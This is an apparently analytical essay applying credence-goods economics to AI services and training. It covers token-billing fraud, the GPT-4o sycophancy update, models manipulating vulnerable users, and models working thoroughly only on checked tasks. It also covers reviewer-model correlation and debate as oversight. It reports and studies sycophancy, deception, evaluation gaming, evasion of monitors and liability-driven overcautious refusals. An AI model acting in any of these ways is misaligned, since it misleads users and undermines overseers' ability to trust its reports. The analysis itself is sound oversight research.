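An AI service can also overcharge in the ordinary sense. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it without seeing all of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that reasoning tokens are "billed as output tokens", and shows one request that used 2,624 of them. *CoIn* (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by at least ten to one.

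The customer can't see the model's hidden reasoning, so she can't count the tokens in it, much as a car owner can't tell whether the mechanic fitted a new part. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could exploit this. It could fill the hidden reasoning with duplicated steps or meaningless text, which is close to charging for work it never did. Or it could quietly instruct the model to think in as many steps as possible. This would be overtreatment, because the model would really produce the extra tokens, and showing the customer the full reasoning wouldn't prevent it.

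Researchers have proposed ways to audit these bills, but the audits depend heavily on evidence the provider supplies. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three of these audits by playing a dishonest provider. In the weakest case, they could raise the reported count of hidden tokens by 1,469 per cent on average without detection, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. When the customer could read all the reasoning, they could still add 50.85 per cent, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. They present no evidence that any company inflates its token counts like this.

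A dishonest provider resembles the mechanic much more closely than a model in training does. The provider sets prices, knows its costs, keeps the money and can decide to lie, while the model gains nothing from the bill. If each token sells for more than it costs to produce, longer reasoning also earns the provider a larger markup, which is the condition for overtreatment in the standard credence-goods model.

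### Where the comparison with the mechanic fails

Training can produce false claims about work without any intent to defraud. For example, OpenAI tested whether its models promise to keep working after a conversation ends, when they cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made such promises. When it did, its reasoning often included a plan to avoid the promise, but its final answer subtly made one anyway, which looks more like a habit than an attempt to deceive. The research draft and the factoring example look more deliberate, so models may sometimes represent the truth before they report something else.

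The illustration gives the same answer with or without intent, since it depends only on which behaviour scores higher. Intent matters more for the remedy. A mechanic who hears that inspectors are coming next month can start behaving better today. In training, a penalty has an effect only after the model has produced the behaviour and an evaluator has caught it. Training also can't reinforce an honest policy that the model never tries, however well it would have scored.

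A model also does not post prices. The developer sets the reward and wants good work as much as the buyer does, which removes one conflict of interest. But the developer may not know what the reward favours. Raters' tastes create the bonus for apparent effort, and the developer may discover its size only when answers grow longer.

The equal-markup result does not hold at all in training. Under verifiability without liability, the evaluator can see how much work the model did but never whether the task needed it, so *q* is 0. The developer can copy equal markups by setting the bonus for full work equal to its cost, *b* = *k*. Honest work, constant quick work and constant full work then all earn 1. In the standard model, an indifferent expert is honest by assumption, but in training a reward difference of 0 multiplies the odds of honest work by *e*^0 = 1 at each step. Those odds therefore stay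 where they started, except for chance and the side effects of training on other tasks.

The same holds whenever an evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones and scores them equally. A flat reward is better than a bonus for unchecked claims because it doesn't push the model towards lying, but something other than the reward has to make the model honest. If the bonus in the illustration is slightly too low, training favours quick work on every task, and if it is slightly too high, training favours full work on every task. The developer has more room for error when the evaluator notices some omissions, because honest work then gets the highest reward across a range of bonuses *q* wide (as long as *q* is no larger than *k*).

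### Whether honesty carries over from checked tasks

A developer might hope that training a model on tasks evaluators can check will also make it honest on tasks they can't. The same model does both, so a habit of doing the work and reporting it accurately could carry over. Suppose evaluators notice 90 per cent of omissions on the checked tasks and none on the rest, and *k* is 0.2. If the model behaves the same way on both kinds of task, training favours honest work once the checked tasks make up more than about 22 per cent of the total. The developer would then not have to solve the credence problem for most tasks.

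This is the best reason I can see for thinking that the economic model is too pessimistic about AI, and some evidence supports it. Researchers at Anthropic compared ways of making models honest when they state things they believe to be false, and found that additional training on general examples of not deceiving people was among the best methods. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled people less with their wrong answers, although the models were trained and evaluated on the same kinds of task.

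The argument depends on the model treating checked and unchecked tasks alike. A model that can tell them apart gets the most reward by working thoroughly on tasks that evaluators check and rushing the rest. This is a realistic worry, since METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. Bad habits can also carry over. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model on two easy tests per task, and its wrong programs then passed tests it had never seen. Even an honest model can report only what it knows. If it wrongly believes that a quick reading was enough, it will sincerely say so, and the user will still have an inadequate summary.

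Counting detected cases of cheating can't show whether honesty has carried over, because the count would also fall if models became better at hiding what they do. METR therefore finds the fairly open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring, as it suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

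## Reputation, trial use and liability

In training, a model benefits from cheating if evaluators are unlikely enough to notice it. The same is true of a seller in a market, but a buyer who notices a fault after paying can stop buying, warn other people or demand compensation. These remedies suit experience goods because the buyer eventually learns what she bought.

### What a lost customer costs the seller

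Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what keeps a firm honest when no court enforces its promises and its managers place no value on honesty. They assume that buyers warn each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Losing customers doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the firm then loses no profit when they leave. The price must be far enough above cost that the continuing profit from good work is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. They compare this extra amount to "protection money" that buyers pay for quality.

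Suppose good work earns the seller a margin *m* in each period, and bad work sold at the same price saves him a further *s*. Buyers detect bad work with probability *q*, and once they detect it they never return. The seller values a euro in the next period at *d* euros today, where *d* is his discount factor. Keeping his customers is then worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), times the margin. Honest supply lasts if

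*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *m* ≥ *s*.

The left side is what the seller can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what he gains. If *d* is 0.9, future sales are worth nine times the margin. With a margin of 1 and a saving of 4, *q* must then be at least 0.44 for him to stay honest, so he will cheat if customers detect a third of his bad work but not if they detect half.

The condition follows from *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), where the margin must be at least *r*/(1 − *γ*) times the saving. Here *r* = (1 − *d*)/*d* is the interest rate per period, and *γ* = 1 − *q* is the chance that buyers do not observe the true quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase.

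The margin needed for honesty rises as detection becomes less likely. In the example, it is 4.4 when buyers detect a tenth of the bad work and 44 when they detect a hundredth. Long before the margin reaches 44, the price may exceed what good work is worth to the buyer, and then only the minimum quality sells. When *q* is zero, as it is for a pure credence attribute, the left side of the condition is zero, so no margin is large enough.

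Slow detection also weakens reputation. Suppose buyers detect every fault, but only after the seller has sold three periods' worth of bad work. With the same numbers, he gains 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84 before they leave, and the sales he then loses are worth only 7.29 today. If they found out after two periods, he would stay honest. A fault that appears only on the busiest day of the year may therefore emerge too late for reputation to prevent it, even though everyone eventually notices it.

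A minimum standard helps by limiting how bad the work can be. If inspection before sale reduces the saving from 4 to 2, the seller stays honest at a detection rate of 0.22. Shapiro finds that such a standard lowers the premium on good products but hurts people who would have preferred something cheaper and worse.

### Reputation in the laboratory

*Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) tested reputation in a game where a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who can then deliver good or bad quality. When sellers were anonymous, buyers did not trust them and were right not to. When buyers could recognise sellers, efficiency quadrupled but reached only a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's complete record had no further effect. Letting buyers choose among sellers almost eliminated the trust problem.

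*Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007) reports the team's next experiment, which added prices. (The 2012 article first circulated as a discussion paper in 2006, and Ruchala later published as Lünser.) The 288 participants played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 30 rounds. Buyers could see the quality each seller had delivered in every past round. They either chose a seller or got one at random, and the price was either fixed at 55 or set by the seller.

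| | Average posted price | Buyers who trusted the seller | Good quality among those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random seller, free price** | 60 | 36% | 60% |
| **Random seller, fixed price** | 55 | 51% | 73% |
| **Chosen seller, free price** | 47 | 85% | 80% |
| **Chosen seller, fixed price** | 55 | 90% | 94% |

Competition on price made quality worse, as the reputation condition would suggest. At a price of 55, a seller earned 25 from good work and 50 from bad. At 45, he earned 15 and 40. Bad work earned him an extra 25 at either price, but an honest seller had less to lose at the lower one. Buyers encouraged the price cuts. When they could choose among sellers with different prices, they bought from the cheapest 85 per cent of the time and from the one with the best record only 58 per cent of the time.

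Quality collapsed at the very end of the game, when a good record no longer had value, so the sellers seem to have been honest mainly because honesty was profitable.

Buyers in these experiments always learned whether the quality was good, unlike buyers in the 2011 credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, where reputation helped much less than liability. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models a case in between, where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. High-quality firms in the model still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

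### Staged release as trial use

AI developers can let users try a model before committing to it. In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches what happens and decides whether to extend it to the rest. Developers often do this as an A/B test, giving different versions to similar groups of users.

A trial of this kind pools far more experience than any one user could have. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 50,000 will include it five times on average. But the developer still has to learn of these faults, and if users rate only one reply in a thousand, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the five receives a rating. Adding users also doesn't make a slow fault appear sooner. Bad tax advice may do no visible harm until an audit two years later, however many people received it during a two-week trial.

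Users also change their behaviour during a trial. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better without answering any given request better, if it leads people to ask for things it already does well. Conversely, a short test can miss a real improvement, because a new model may have an ability that users have not yet discovered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days of releasing it. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

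The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

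The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a form of trial use, but it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, none of which show whether advice turned out well. A user told that her plan to leave her job is brave can rate the reply at once, months before she learns whether leaving was a good idea. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The reputation condition assumes that buyers punish bad work when they notice it, but in this case some users may have rewarded it.

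The case also shows that use can reveal a fault. OpenAI changed its mind after two days of wide release, partly because of user feedback. The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could comment before release. Written comments may help more than a larger number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a tester can explain what seems wrong with an answer she enjoyed.

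### Training on what users like

Some researchers had seen the danger before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This could easily go unnoticed in the average rating from a staged release. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this would happen in a real service.

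*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. The Meta team trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when users tried those versions.

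Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model, giving predicted Love reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and the tone became bubblier. When they optimised too strongly for this reward, the model began ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the reaction to close a conversation warmly. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores.

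Han and colleagues defend the signal partly because it predicts repeat use. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. This is a correlation, and repeat use is a doubtful sign of quality here. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm loses customers when it cheats them, but a flattering chatbot may keep them.

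Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small preference for agreement can grow. If, among the answers a model gives before RLHF, those that endorse the user's stated belief have a higher average reward than those that don't, RLHF makes endorsement more common, at least at first. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also propose a change to training meant to cancel the effect.

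The problem has outlasted the GPT-4o update. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved stages of openly available models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer because a user objected, while every model with further training did so to some extent. The further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings alone caused this behavior.

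### Rewards for observed outcomes

A developer could instead wait and reward the model based on the outcome. For a shopping assistant, that means asking the customer a month later whether the laptop does what she needed, rather than at the end of the chat whether she is satisfied. The model then gains nothing by raising her hopes. But each piece of feedback takes a month, and many customers will not reply.

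*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome to shorten the wait. A real or simulated user acts on the model's advice, a second model predicts what follows, and the user gives feedback after seeing the prediction. The feedback is only as good as the prediction. A simulator with the product's specifications can determine whether a laptop has enough memory, because the customer could have checked that before buying. It has no such advantage in predicting whether a congestion charge will suit a city better than cheaper buses.

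Rewards based on real outcomes still miss some faults. If the developer rewards a program only for working, a needlessly long program of 400 lines gets the same reward as a 40-line program that does the same job.

### What liability can reach

A seller can promise to repair or replace a product that fails. He then bears the cost of poor quality that he knew about and the buyer did not, but such a warranty seldom covers everything. Shapiro's example is a washing machine that the buyer expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one. The warranty also has to be enforced, and Rogerson (1981) notes that the cost of litigation can make a legally enforceable contract unenforceable in practice.

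Legal liability for AI work has similar limits. It works only if somebody observes the loss, shows that the output caused it, and can recover enough money to cover it.

| Failure | Observed? | Attributable? | Compensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A checkout page crashes during a sale** | Yes | Usually, from server records | Yes, as lost sales |
| **A rare fault charges a customer twice** | If she reads her statement | If someone investigates | Yes, but rarely worth a lawsuit |
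| **A tenant accepts too low a settlement on a chatbot's advice** | Seldom | With difficulty | Yes, if she finds out |
| **Flattery encourages someone to leave a good job** | Yes | With difficulty, since the choice was hers | In part |
| **A patch is ten times longer than necessary** | Seldom | With difficulty | In principle, as maintenance costs |

The effects of these conditions multiply. If half of the victims notice a loss, half of those can prove its cause and half of those sue, the developer pays for an eighth of the harm. A court could in principle restore the incentive by awarding eight times the loss, but no multiple helps when nobody notices the loss, when the harm is larger than the developer can pay, or when money can't repair it.

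Liability still has an advantage over reputation, because it doesn't depend on repeat business. A customer who buys once can sue, and a firm that is leaving the market may still have assets to lose. But liability mainly deters underwork that fails visibly, and it can encourage overwork. A developer who fears lawsuits may train a model to add warnings and refuse reasonable requests, since users rarely sue over an answer that is too cautious.

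### Short-lived models and long-lived developers

A model version may last only months, which seems to leave little time to build a reputation. This could matter because, as Klein and Leffler show, a firm has no reason to deliver quality in its last period of sales if everyone knows when that period is. Buyers expect this and won't pay for quality then, so the firm has no reason to deliver it in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

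The natural reply is that the reputation belongs to the developer and outlasts any one version. OpenAI had a reason to fix GPT-4o regardless of how long the model would last. The earlier example supports this reply. For a patient developer with a discount factor of 0.99, future sales are worth 99 times the margin instead of nine, so the required detection rate falls from 44 per cent to about 4 per cent.

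A developer is also easier to catch in one respect than a mechanic, who can cheat one stranger while treating his regulars well. A fault in a widely used model affects many people, and one researcher or outside auditor can warn them all by publishing it. Tyran and Huck find in *Consumer Networks and Firm Reputation* that markets work better when buyers share their experiences, even if each buyer has few contacts.

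But when developers replace models frequently, evidence about each model becomes outdated. Klein and Leffler assume that information about a cheater never loses its value. If users discover a fault after a year, the developer can truthfully say that it has since retired the model, and users can't easily tell whether the new one has the same fault. A fault that takes a long time to discover may therefore do the developer little harm even when someone finds it.

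Buyers may also give a reputation more weight than it deserves. A developer whose AI writes programs that run and translations that read well has earned trust for qualities that customers could observe. That record is evidence about qualities they cannot observe only to the extent that the same training produces both.

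## Second opinions

Reputation and liability do little about faults that nobody notices. A buyer can look for such faults by asking another expert, who has the skill she lacks. The second expert may correct the first, and the first may be more honest if he knows the buyer could ask somebody else.

### How a second diagnosis disciplines the first

Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) examines how customers discipline experts by getting several opinions. In his model, experts are liable for fixing the customer's problem, but customers can't verify which service they received, so experts are tempted to overcharge.

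Suppose half of all problems are minor. A minor repair costs a garage 2 and a major one costs 6, and every garage has to charge 4 for a minor repair and 6 for a major one. A garage that admits a problem is minor earns 2. A garage that calls it major but makes only the minor repair earns 4 if the driver accepts and nothing if the driver refuses. Overcharging is therefore more profitable only if drivers accept more than half of these recommendations.

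Second opinions can't make every garage honest at these prices. If all garages were honest, a second garage would repeat the first one's diagnosis, so no driver would pay for it. But if no driver sought a second opinion, every garage would overcharge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe an outcome in which garages sometimes exaggerate and drivers sometimes seek a second opinion.

In the example, if a second visit costs 0.3 and garages exaggerate a quarter of minor problems, a driver who hears "major" has a 20 per cent chance of having a minor problem. A second garage would tell her so three times in four. She therefore has a 15 per cent chance of saving 2, which is worth exactly the 0.3 she would pay for the visit. If drivers reject about 57 per cent of expensive recommendations on a first visit and none on a second, garages also have nothing to gain by changing their behaviour.

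The same costs and prices can also lead to a worse outcome, in which garages exaggerate 60 per cent of minor problems. More drivers then have a minor problem without knowing it, but the second garage is less likely to tell them, and the chance of saving 2 is again 15 per cent. A second opinion is worth little if almost all garages are honest or almost all cheat.

If garages can set any price, some of them specialise in minor repairs instead. Drivers can believe these garages because they lose the sale if they call a problem major and must fix the car if they call it minor. Wolinsky expects shopping around by customers to keep experts honest where visits and diagnoses are cheap, and reputation to do so where they are expensive.

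### When cheaper search increases cheating

Cheaper second opinions can either reduce or increase fraud. In the example, cutting the cost of a second visit from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the rate of exaggeration from 25 to 13 per cent in the better outcome but raises it from 60 to 77 per cent in the worse one.

In *Search and Competition in Expert Markets*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) find the reverse pattern when experts set their own prices. Buyers in their model can verify the treatment, so a cheating expert has to carry out the unnecessary repair. Some buyers compare every expert at no cost, and the others pay for each visit after the first. Lower search costs reduce cheating where it is common and increase it where it is rare. Once search costs are low enough, all experts are honest.

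Their formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose there are four experts, and 30 per cent of buyers compare them all. Half of the problems are major, a minor repair is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and a major repair costs the expert 2 more than a minor one. Fixing a major problem must also be worth much more than it costs. Experts then cheat on 19 per cent of minor problems if an extra visit costs 1, 41 per cent if it costs 0.8, and none if it costs 0.15.

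When few experts cheat, lower search costs mainly make the honest ones compete harder with each other, so cheating becomes relatively more profitable. When search costs are very low, competition makes the two treatments equally profitable, which has the same effect as equal markups. Adding experts can also either raise or lower cheating. In one example that Cao and colleagues calculate, going from two experts to five raises cheating from 12 to 72 per cent, and in another it lowers cheating from 46 to 35 per cent.

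Buyers may also uncover fraud while looking for an expert who suits them better. In *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025), customers differ in which expert suits them, as patients do with doctors. A patient who dislikes her doctor's manner may see another doctor and discover that the first exaggerated her problem. This risk can keep doctors honest if search costs are low and the profit from exaggerating is small. A platform that screens out poor matches can increase cheating because more patients stay with the first doctor they see.

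### Rewarding a careful diagnosis

An expert may also fail to examine the problem properly. A second opinion can help even though the buyer can't see how much effort the expert made. Suppose a fault could have any of ten causes. A mechanic who examines the car finds the right one, while one who guesses has a one in ten chance of agreeing with a careful colleague. If drivers buy a repair only after two diagnoses match, careful mechanics get more of the business.

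How much a mechanic gains from being careful depends on what the other mechanics do. If they all guess at random, a careful diagnosis matches theirs no more often than another guess would. If they all blame the battery without looking, their diagnoses always match, and a mechanic who looks may lose business.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that price competition further weakens the incentive to diagnose carefully, because a mechanic who cuts his price has less profit to cover the cost of a careful diagnosis. In their model, price controls that limit this competition make the market work better. In *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets*, Baumann and Rasch (2024) allow experts to misdiagnose minor problems, and find that when experts become better at diagnosis, more frequent fraud may offset the improvement.

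### What buyers gain in practice

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that overtreatment in a laboratory market fell significantly when buyers could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions became cheaper, buyers sought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. The market became more efficient only when search costs were low, because at higher costs the extra spending on search used up the savings from less overtreatment.

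A field experiment was less encouraging. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, sent customers with a broken computer to 103 German repair shops. Some customers said that another shop had found a hardware fault, which was true. Others added that the other shop had called the fault irreparable, which was false. Shops fixed 76 per cent of the computers when customers mentioned no earlier opinion and 74 per cent when they mentioned one. The average price of a successful repair rose from 189 to 228 euros, and the price was highest after the false diagnosis.

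Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on her second visit to accept whatever it tells her, as customers do in Wolinsky's model. A false diagnosis may also show that she knows little about computers. But the experiment tested only whether mentioning an earlier opinion helps. A customer who keeps quiet about the first offer can still compare it with the second and take the better one.

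Language models sometimes drop a correct answer when a user objects, so a user who wants an independent opinion should ask a second model the original question before showing it the first model's answer.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A second opinion from a language model may cost a few cents, so the price of search is seldom the main obstacle. A second model can catch bad answers, but it deters them only if the developer uses its verdicts in training.

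How many bad answers a second model catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of flaws will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6 per cent.

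More reviewers of the same kind may add very little. In one simple model with a correlation of 0.6 between reviewers' errors, the reviewers all succeed or fail together on 60 per cent of flawed outputs and err independently on the rest.

| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, if correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 20% | 20% |
| **Two** | 4% | 13.6% |
| **Three** | 0.8% | 12.3% |
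| **A very large number** | Almost 0% | 12% |

A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one whose misses overlap more with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws and the second independently misses 30 per cent, both miss only 6 per cent. But extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Two independent reviewers who each object to 10 per cent of sound outputs will together object to 19 per cent.

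Language models often learn from similar text and by similar methods, which is a reason to expect similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

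The 60 per cent figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation of 0.6. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong options that would fool unrelated reviewers too. Agreement on a wrong answer misleads a user who relies on it, whatever the cause.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone. Roughly, the measure is

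(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so an observed agreement of 91 per cent would give 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option.

When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and the bias remained after adjusting for differences in accuracy. Models' tendency to favour their own work therefore seems to extend to work by similar models. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar errors. If this trend continues, second opinions will become less informative just as outputs become harder for people to judge.

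### The greedy doctor

A developer might try to make models honest by rewarding them when they agree with each other. Kirchner tests a version of this idea in a blog post, *The Greedy Doctor Problem*. A rich patient with no medical knowledge wants to hire a doctor who cares only about money. The patient has to design a payment scheme that produces correct diagnoses, although he can't tell whether a diagnosis is correct.

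In Kirchner's simple model, each visit is like a fair coin toss. The patient is healthy or needs treatment with equal probability, the doctor sees which, and the fee depends only on what the doctor reports. If the patient pays for each disease found, the doctor always finds one. If he pays for good news, he always gets good news. A flat fee removes both temptations, but it also removes any reason to report what the doctor sees, so the reports may be random. (In the standard credence-goods model, a flat fee works because of liability.)

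The patient could hire two doctors and pay them only when they agree, but both could then say "healthy" every time. Kirchner therefore changes the fees so that one doctor earns money only when both say "healthy", and the other only when both say "treatment". The doctors now have a reason to vary their reports together, and they can use the patient's real condition to coordinate because both can see it.

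Kirchner tried this with two simple learning programs as the doctors. At first they failed to cooperate, and each kept giving the diagnosis that earned it money. When he forced them to cooperate, they coordinated on the truth in about half the cases. In the other half, they reported the opposite, because nothing in the payments tied the word "healthy" to being healthy. The doctors could also take turns and ignore the patient.

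| What both doctors do | Visits on which one of them earns a fee | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Report the patient's condition** | 100% | 100% |
| **Report the opposite** | 100% | 0% |
| **Alternate between the two reports** | 100% | 50% |
| **Guess independently** | 50% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the two doctors always agree, their diagnoses are a balanced mix, and the payments are identical, so the patient can't tell from agreement alone which row he is in. Forbidding the doctors to talk doesn't solve the problem, because each can infer the other's report from whether the fee arrives.

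Kirchner's last proposal replaces the second doctor with a detective who tries to predict each diagnosis from the previous ten. The patient withholds the fee when the detective can predict the diagnoses. A doctor who always gives the same diagnosis, or who alternates, soon earns nothing. The learning program had no source of randomness except the patient's condition, so it began to base its diagnoses on that. Half of the simulated doctors still reported the opposite of what they saw.

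A doctor with a random number generator could earn as much without examining anyone. Kirchner suggests using an exact copy of the doctor as the detective, since the copy could reproduce any numbers the doctor's generator produced. The patient's condition would then be the only thing the doctor knew that the detective didn't.

The larger difficulty is that real conditions are seldom like fair coin tosses, as Kirchner partly concedes. Suppose 95 per cent of patients are healthy. A detective who always predicts "healthy" is right about an honest doctor 95 per cent of the time, so the honest doctor earns a fee on only 5 per cent of visits. A doctor who diagnoses by tossing a coin earns a fee on half. Kirchner expects biased coins to work much like fair ones, but if the fee depends only on being unpredictable, it seems to reward random diagnoses over honest ones when the coin is biased.

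One reader of the post proposed paying the doctor for as long as the patient lives, with a small deduction for each disease diagnosed and a large one for each disease missed. This scheme favours true reports, because illness and death don't depend on what the doctors say. But it works only if the patient eventually learns what was wrong with him, and Kirchner's puzzle assumes that he doesn't.

### Two models before a weaker judge

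Debate gives the two experts opposing interests. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Only one debater can win, so neither gains by agreeing to a false answer, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who could not have found a faulty step in a long calculation may be able to check it once a debater points to it, which would turn a credence attribute into a search attribute for that judge.

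*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hearing two language models argue for different answers helps a judge choose the right one. The questions were about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Judges did worse with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than after a debate. More persuasive models helped the judges in debates, but not when they were the only adviser.

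The setting suited debate because the judge could check some of the evidence. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed which quotations were genuine. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned a side at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

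Later work used more contested questions and larger gaps in ability. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people's judgements of factual claims about COVID-19 were about 10 per cent more accurate after a debate than after advice from one model. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The estimate was about 52 per cent for debate, which is too low for a strong safeguard, and below 14 per cent for three other oversight games.

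Debate also works only if at least one debater recognises the error. If both models learned the same false claim in training, neither will challenge it, and the judge will see them agree on it.

### How a novice can choose between experts

When two experts disagree, a person who can't judge the question directly may still have some evidence about which of them to believe. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

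A novice often can't tell whether an argument's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect only skill at debating. The warning applies strongly to language models, because training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing. A novice learns more from an objection she can check, such as that a quotation does not appear in the cited source, than from how smoothly it is answered.

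Numbers count only if the other experts have some independence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. In general, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false).

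If the second reviewer blindly follows the first, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose instead that the two reviewers from the earlier example always approve sound work and each miss 20 per cent of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, the second approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 1/0.2 = 5. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer misses 68 per cent of the flaws that the first missed, so the second approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. Ten models from different companies may provide little more evidence than two experts.

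People can judge a human expert's competence by degrees, licences and professional standing. They can judge a model's by benchmarks and outside audits, though only for the tasks these cover.

Advice is harder to judge by the interests behind it when it comes from an AI model. A novice can discount a surgeon's advice to operate if the surgeon earns more by operating, especially if the rival expert has nothing to gain. Models don't earn fees, but their developers and the firms that deploy them do, and users usually can't see the instructions or rewards that shaped an answer. Two competing models may also share a bias towards pleasing the user, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

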